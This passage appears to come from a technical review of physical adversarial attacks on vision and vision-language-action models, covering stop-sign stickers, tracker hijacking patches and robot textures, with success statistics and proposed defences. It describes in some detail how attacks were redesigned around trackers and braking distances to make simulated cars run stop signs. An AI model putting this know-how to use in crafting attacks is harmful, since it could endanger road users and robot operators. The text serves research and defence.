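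Chen and colleagues also found that some frames in a sequence matter more than others. Their search gives more weight to frames in which the view changes quickly or abruptly, such as those at the moment of grasping. On OpenVLA, this raised the failure rate to 88.1%, compared with 82.1% when all frames counted equally and 73.7% with random weights. TARA's weights instead balance whole clips by the visible area of the texture, without singling out decisive moments within a clip.

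*UniTexture* (Dai, Dai et al., 2026) tested whether one texture on a plate or bowl could work as an attack across ten simulated tasks with different instructions and movements. Across two models, two sets of tasks and both objects, the average task success rate fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. Random-noise textures lowered it only to about 81%, so roughly 33 points of the drop depend on the optimised patterns.

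They then reused the textures on the other set of ten tasks, which has the same plate and bowl. The results are clearest for the model π0.5 because its weights stayed the same for both sets.

| Object | Tasks in the test | Noise texture | Texture made for these tasks | Texture made for the other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | Goal | 97% | 77% | 74% |
| Bowl | Goal | 95% | 72% | 81% |
| Plate | Spatial | 97% | 33% | 78% |
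| Bowl | Spatial | 98% | 40% | 53% |

The figures are the robot's success rates, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. A reused texture always did more harm than noise. On the plate in the Goal tasks, it worked about as well as the texture made for those tasks, but in the Spatial tasks it lost most of its effect. Unlike Xia and colleagues, Dai and colleagues did not vary content and movement separately, so either could have caused the loss.

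## From misread frames to wrong decisions

The software in a car or robot usually combines the model's output over many frames before it brakes or closes a gripper. An attack may therefore fool the model on most frames and change nothing, while fooling it on a few frames at the right moment can have lasting effects. Most success rates in this field are measured over frames or clips, not decisions. Eykholt and colleagues filmed their stickers from a moving car, but their 84.8% success rate is still a share of frames, and TARA's rates are shares of clips.

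### Votes, tracks and memory

The simplest way to combine frames is a vote, in which the system accepts whatever most of the recent frames show. A tracker keeps an object on its list through short gaps in detection. A memory keeps the object longer, until the system no longer needs it, such as when the car has passed the sign.

Suppose a patch makes a detector miss a stop sign with probability 0.85 in each of ten frames, and that the frames are independent. The chance of ten misses in a row is

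$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

A system that remembers any single detection would therefore overlook the sign on only one approach in five. A system that takes a majority vote would overlook it on 99% of approaches, because six misses out of ten are enough. But remembering single detections makes a system more vulnerable to an attack that makes the detector report a sign that isn't there, because one such error is enough to store the false sign.

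| How the system decides over ten frames | Hiding a sign, with success in 85% of frames | Faking a sign, with success in 15% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| From one frame | 85% | 15% |
| By majority (at least six frames) | 99% | 0.1% |
| By remembering any detection | 20% | 80% |

Misses in neighbouring frames aren't independent, because the frames show almost the same view. If the detector misses the sign in 85% of frames overall, but in 95% of the frames that follow a miss, the chance of ten misses in a row rises to 0.85 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.54. If each approach to the sign consists entirely of misses or entirely of detections, the chance is 0.85. Yuan and Zhang's uneven road results suggest that misses come in long stretches, because a patch can work on one part of an approach and fail on another.

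### A stop sign in a simulated drive

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, would make a self-driving car run a stop sign. RP₂ is the method behind the printed stickers that fooled YOLO outdoors in 2018.

The researchers filmed printed copies of the altered signs with a phone, from 45 m to 4 m away, and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they then removed the sign from the car's detections as often as the detectors had missed it in each range. The rest of the car's software, including a tracker, a planner and controls for braking and steering, worked as usual.

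The car stopped in time in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), although the most successful attack succeeded on 71.2% of frames. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3 still found the sign altered by SIB in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was already tracking it before the car had to brake. The attacks worked best at long range, where a miss does no harm if the detector finds the sign a moment later.

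The 71.2% also overstates the pattern's effect. That figure is for RP₂ on YOLOv2, which never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m, and Wang and colleagues count those misses as successes. Averaged over the nine ranges, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign in 66.4% of frames, so the attack added less than 5 percentage points. FTE on YOLOv5 added 15 points, from 26.0% to 41.0%.

The researchers then redesigned two of the attacks to take the car's motion into account. Earlier searches had given every apparent size of the sign equal weight. For a sign of width L that appears w pixels wide, the number of frames N at each apparent width depends on the car's speed v, the camera's focal length f and its frame rate η:

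$$\left|\frac{dN}{dw}\right| = \frac{\eta f L}{v\,w^2}$$

At a constant speed, a car takes as long to drive from 40 m to 30 m as from 20 m to 10 m. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 75 cm sign grows from 19 to 25 pixels wide on the first stretch and from 38 to 75 on the second. The sign therefore appears in far more frames at each small width than at each large one, and the new search gives small widths correspondingly more weight. The search also covers only the distances that affect the outcome, from where the detector can first find the sign to where the car can no longer stop in time.

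| Attack and detector | Misses at the decisive distances, before and after the redesign | Redesigned attack, 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The last three columns show how often the car crossed the stop line. The original attacks scored 0% in all six cases. A slow car is harder to fool because it can stop in a shorter distance, so the attack has to keep working closer to the sign, where the detector has more detail. The 10% result also required smoothing the pattern.

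The researchers left out the cases marked with dashes because the car sometimes ran an unaltered sign too, although their first set of results contains no such violations at any speed. Each percentage comes from ten runs, so 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

The original attacks failed partly because the simulated car could brake hard. With gentle braking of 3.4 m/s² from 35 mph, the stopping distance increases from about 20 m to 36 m, which is in the range where FTE worked best. The original attack then caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. The researchers give no violation rate for an unaltered sign under gentle braking, and YOLOv5 often missed unaltered signs at that distance.

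Pedestrians were another exception. An existing adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned one in 82%. Again, there is no published collision rate for ordinary clothes. The finding that earlier attacks did not affect the car's behaviour therefore applies to stop signs and firm braking.

The simulator also removed detections at random, treating the frames in each distance range as independent. Failures that persist across frames would produce longer runs of misses and more violations. Persistence would have made little difference for SIB on YOLOv3, which hid the sign in fewer than 10% of frames between 15 and 20 m, but it could matter for attacks that succeed about half the time.

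### Four production cars

Several of the same researchers next tested cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them on the roof of a car park, past altered signs. They recreated the RP₂, SIB and FTE attacks, using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN to make the patterns because they had no access to the cars' own software. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern.

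The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, one car missed the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

The researchers found that three of the four cars have what they call spatial memory. They displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. The three cars kept the sign in memory until they passed its position. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds.

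They propose two measures that take this memory into account, one for hiding a sign and one for faking one:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1-f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

The approach has length d and n equal segments, and $f_i$ is the share of frames in segment i in which the attack works. A car at speed v needs time t to store a sign, so the exponent is the number of opportunities to store it in each segment. At 25 mph, with t equal to half a second, a 30 m approach contains about 5.4 opportunities. A hiding attack that works in 80% of frames throughout has a 30% chance of success, while an attack that fakes a sign in 20% of frames has a 70% chance.

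The researchers applied the first measure to tests in which the attacker knew the detector:

| Hiding attack | Average success on frames, 0–30 m | Success in the weakest 5 m | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

A single weak stretch is enough to ruin a hiding attack. For faked signs, accounting for the car's memory raises the estimated success instead. SIB's sign-faking version worked on about a third as many frames as its sign-hiding version, but its estimated success against a car with memory is 87.6%. Attackers may therefore gain little from making a fake sign work over a wider range of distances. One technique designed to do this raised a fake sign's success on frames by 22 percentage points, but raised its estimated success against a car with memory only from 98.2%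 to 100%.

These measures also treat the opportunities as independent, so they probably underestimate hiding attacks whose successes persist. They describe what the car displays, not whether it can stop. A sign first recognised 5 m away counts as a failed attack, although a car at 25 mph needs about 10 m to stop even with hard braking. RP₂ was weakest between 5 and 10 m, so part of its low score comes from detections that would come too late for the car to stop.

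Memory can't fully explain the failures on the roof either. The one car without memory resisted all six patterns, and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Poor transfer is an obvious alternative explanation, because the attackers made their patterns for different models. But the experiment changed the model, the camera and the system around them at once, so we can't separately estimate how well the patterns generalise.

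The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, so a 50 m approach took 22 seconds instead of the 4.5 it would take at 25 mph. This gave a car with memory about five times as many frames in which to detect the sign. Three failed attacks in three runs are also consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 63% in any one combination, though 84 failures in 90 runs make a high overall rate very unlikely.

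These results weaken earlier claims that a high average success rate over frames, or over most distances, makes an attack dangerous to a car. They also weaken claims that success on several research models predicts success on commercial ones. The paper that introduced FTE reported fooling one commercial vehicle, but FTE fooled none of the four cars here.

Success against one commercial system may not show a general weakness. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. The rooftop tests don't refute this result, because they covered only hiding attacks, while the paper's perturbations were tailored to speed-limit signs. But the tests do give good reason not to extend the paper's claim to other cars.

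### Attacks on tracking

An attacker can also exploit the way a tracker follows objects between frames. Most trackers predict where each known object will be in the next frame, then match the predictions to the new detections. They usually score each match by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the tracker matches a person's identity to the wrong box, later predictions start from that box, so the mistake can outlast the frames that caused it.

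In 2019, Wiyatno and Xu designed a poster that made a tracker lock on to it when the person being tracked walked past. A year later, Jia and colleagues introduced tracker hijacking for cars. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that tracker hijacking can add or remove an object by changing a single frame.

A single false detection can be enough to make a tracker lose an object. Suppose a parked car's box is 60 pixels wide, and a false detection replaces it with one 10 pixels to the left. A tracker that did no smoothing would infer a speed of 10 pixels per frame, and six frames later its predicted box would no longer overlap the real car. Practical trackers smooth their estimates, which slows the drift, but they also keep a lost object for several frames and accept a new one only after repeated detections. During that time, the vehicle using the tracker has a wrong position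 for the parked car, or none.

A later digital attack, Tracklet-Switch, adds noise to certain frames as two pedestrians cross paths, so that the tracker swaps their identities. In Long and colleagues' example, the swap takes fewer than ten frames.

*PapMOT* carries out this kind of attack with a printed patch. Long and colleagues describe it as the first physical attack on systems that track several objects. The patch makes the detector report an extra person, whose box competes with the real person's box for the same identity. A box around the patch alone would usually lose because it overlaps too little with the person's box. For example, if the person's box is 60 by 180 pixels and the patch's box is 60 by 60, their IoU is one third. *PapMOT* therefore optimises the patch to produce a false box that closely matches the person's box and to lower the detector's confidence in the real one.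 It also uses Expectation over Transformation.

Long and colleagues report that the patch disrupted the trackers ByteTrack and FairMOT in digital tests, and that printed copies also worked. Their main score is the average drop in two tracking measures divided by the share of boxes under attack. If attacking 5% of the boxes lowers both measures by 10 points, the score is 2, or 200%. The score is hard to compare with other results because it isn't a success rate.

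A pattern that hides a sign has to work throughout the decisive part of an approach, whereas an attack that swaps an object's identity may need to succeed in only a few frames. A patch that works in a narrow range of conditions could therefore do lasting damage if the camera meets those conditions at the right moment. Longer runs of misses still matter when the aim is to make an object vanish, which is why Huang and colleagues, in their work on printed clothes, penalised detections that interrupt them.

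### Robots that change their own view

A camera on a pole records the same scene whether or not the model misreads it. A robot acts on its errors, and those actions change what its camera records next:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t) \qquad\quad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) \qquad\quad o_{t+1} = C(s_{t+1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the camera image at step t, π is the model that chooses the action $a_t$, and $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function f represents the physics, and C represents the camera. A small error can grow if it leads to views where the model makes more errors, or it can disappear if it turns the camera away from the pattern.

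Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the second possibility in *Beyond the Patch*. Their simulated robot has a camera on its wrist and has to reach a soup can near a mustard bottle with an adversarial texture. A texture optimised only to disrupt the robot's movements made it fail in 15.2% of attempts. When the robot veered off, the bottle left the camera's view and the robot recovered. A texture that drew the robot towards the bottle stayed in view, and the failure rate rose to 81.8%. The robot reached the bottle in 80.4% of attempts, compared with almost none for the first texture, so it didn't end up there by chance.

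The shape of the object also mattered. Lee and colleagues compared a textured object with a flat patch made by the same method. From nearly head-on, the robot went to the object in 78% of attempts and to the patch in 73%. At angles of 70 to 90 degrees, the rates fell to 34% and 11%. The patch's rate fell further because foreshortening shrinks a flat patch much more than a solid object.

Because near and far views conflicted, Lee and colleagues started the search with distant views, which establish large shapes, then moved closer to add detail. The failure rate was 81.8% with this order, 75.4% with all distances mixed together and 69.4% with the reverse order.

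In simulation, dim light lowered the failure rate from 81.1% to 72.2%, and bright light raised it to 84.7%. The researchers then tested printed objects with a real robot in two settings, using steady light at five levels and changing light from an LED monitor.

| Light on the real robot | Failed, setting A | Went to the adversarial object, A | Failed, setting B | Went to the adversarial object, B |
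|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, three levels | 67–70% | 50–53% | 60–63% | 47–50% |
| Bright, two levels | 73% | 53–57% | 67% | 50–53% |
| Changing | 50% | 37% | 50% | 33% |

These results are valuable because few experiments vary real light while the camera moves. The attack remained effective under different levels of steady light but became less effective when the light changed during the task. The rates are consistent with 30 attempts per condition, which would give a 50% rate a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The drop appears in both settings, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Lee and colleagues give no failure rate for the real robot without the attack. The share of attempts that ended at the adversarial object is therefore better evidence of the attack's effect than the failure rate, since a robot failing for other reasons would not be particularly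 likely to end up there.

Chen and colleagues also tested printed textures on a real robot arm that picks up and places objects in front of a single camera. The arm failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials with their Tex3D textures, depending on how far the object was from its expected position. It failed in 49.8% to 56.6% with flat patches made using Expectation over Transformation, and in 40.8% to 50.8% with patches made without it. With 100 trials per condition, the smallest gap between the textures and the better patches, about 10 points, could be due to chance, but the largest, about 18 points, is harder to explain that way.

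The published physical results do not show how much the texture raised the real arm's failure rate, because they include no failure rate for ordinary objects. In simulation, that rate averaged 24.1% for OpenVLA and 2.8% to 4.7% for the three other models. The texture would account for about 43 percentage points of the real arm's failure rate if the arm failed on ordinary objects as often as the simulated OpenVLA, and about 65 if it failed as rarely as the best model.

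In the simulations, textures made for the whole movement caused more failures than textures made from a single frame. OpenVLA's failure rate rose to 69.0% with a single-frame texture and to 88.1% with one made for the whole sequence. On π0.5, a newer model that is more reliable without an attack, the rates were 45.4% and 69.3%. The search gives extra weight to the moment of grasping, which makes sense because a failed grasp spoils everything after it, even if the model reads every later frame correctly.

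Dai and colleagues designed UniTexture, the shared texture for ten tasks, to make the gripper mistakenly move upward. To measure this effect, they ran the model twice at each step from the same position, once with the texture and once without, and let the robot carry out only the result from the run with the texture. This separates the texture's immediate effect from the consequences of earlier mistakes.

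On π0.5, the texture on the bowl shifted the robot's movements strongly in the intended direction in the Spatial tasks, with a score of 17.9 compared with 0.8 for random noise. On OpenVLA, the same kind of texture cut the success rate to 25%, from 53% with noise, but the average shift pointed away from the target, with a score of −2.4. A texture that disrupts the robot across tasks therefore doesn't necessarily let the attacker control its movements.

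### Checks that compare frames

Trackers and memories already provide some defence against hiding attacks because they don't rely on the current frame alone. Wang and colleagues point out that further defence against these attacks would be fairly easy in a car with memory, since it has to reveal the sign only once. A defence against faked signs would have to work every time the car could store one. They leave tests of such defences to future work.

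The simulated drives are the best evidence here on attackers who know the system they are attacking. When the researchers redesigned their patterns around the tracker and the braking distance, violations rose from 0% to an average of 72% across the six cases. So the system's resistance to patterns designed without regard to the tracker was a poor guide to its resistance to an informed attacker. The same caution applies to the tests on production cars, because the attacks used in them predate the discovery of the cars' memory.

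Cleaning up each frame separately is not an adequate defence. Chen and colleagues tested compression, added noise, blur and coarser colours against Tex3D in simulation, and the robot's failure rate stayed between 86.6% and 87.3%. A fixed texture that works across changes of view already works despite similar losses of detail.

A system could instead look for answers that change without a good reason, such as a sign that keeps appearing and disappearing. If an attack hides the sign with probability p in each frame, independently, two neighbouring frames disagree with probability

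$$2p(1-p)$$

Checking for disagreement between consecutive frames is less likely to catch an attack that generalises well, because such an attack produces a steady wrong answer. If errors are independent from frame to frame, two consecutive frames disagree 50% of the time under an attack that works in half the frames, but less than 10% of the time under one that works in 95%. Errors that persist across frames produce even fewer disagreements. The check would also raise false alarms at long range. YOLOv5 found the unaltered stop sign in only 52.3% of frames between 30 and 35 m, so its answers could change almost as often as under an attack that works in half the frames.

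Comparing detections over the whole approach with those from a normal approach could reveal more. YOLOv5 found the unaltered sign in 89.4% of frames between 25 and 30 m. With the redesigned attack, it found the sign in 0.3% of frames at that distance, about half the frames between 15 and 20 m, and nearly all between 10 and 15 m. A sign first detected so close on an open road is suspicious, though a parked van could also hide a sign until then. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop, so the warning might come too late for the car to stop at the sign but in time to report it. A pattern that hid the sign until the car reached it would not produce this late detection.

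An independent source of information doesn't have this weakness. In the simulation study, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's results with those of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from every camera angle doesn't remove the person's shape from the lidar measurements. Lidar is less help with a stop sign, because the shape shows that a sign is there but not what is written on it.

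Chen and colleagues propose filtering out implausible robot movements. That might stop a sudden jerk of the gripper, but the robot that Lee and colleagues misled reached normally for the wrong object. To catch that error, a filter would have to identify the object without relying on the view that misled the robot.
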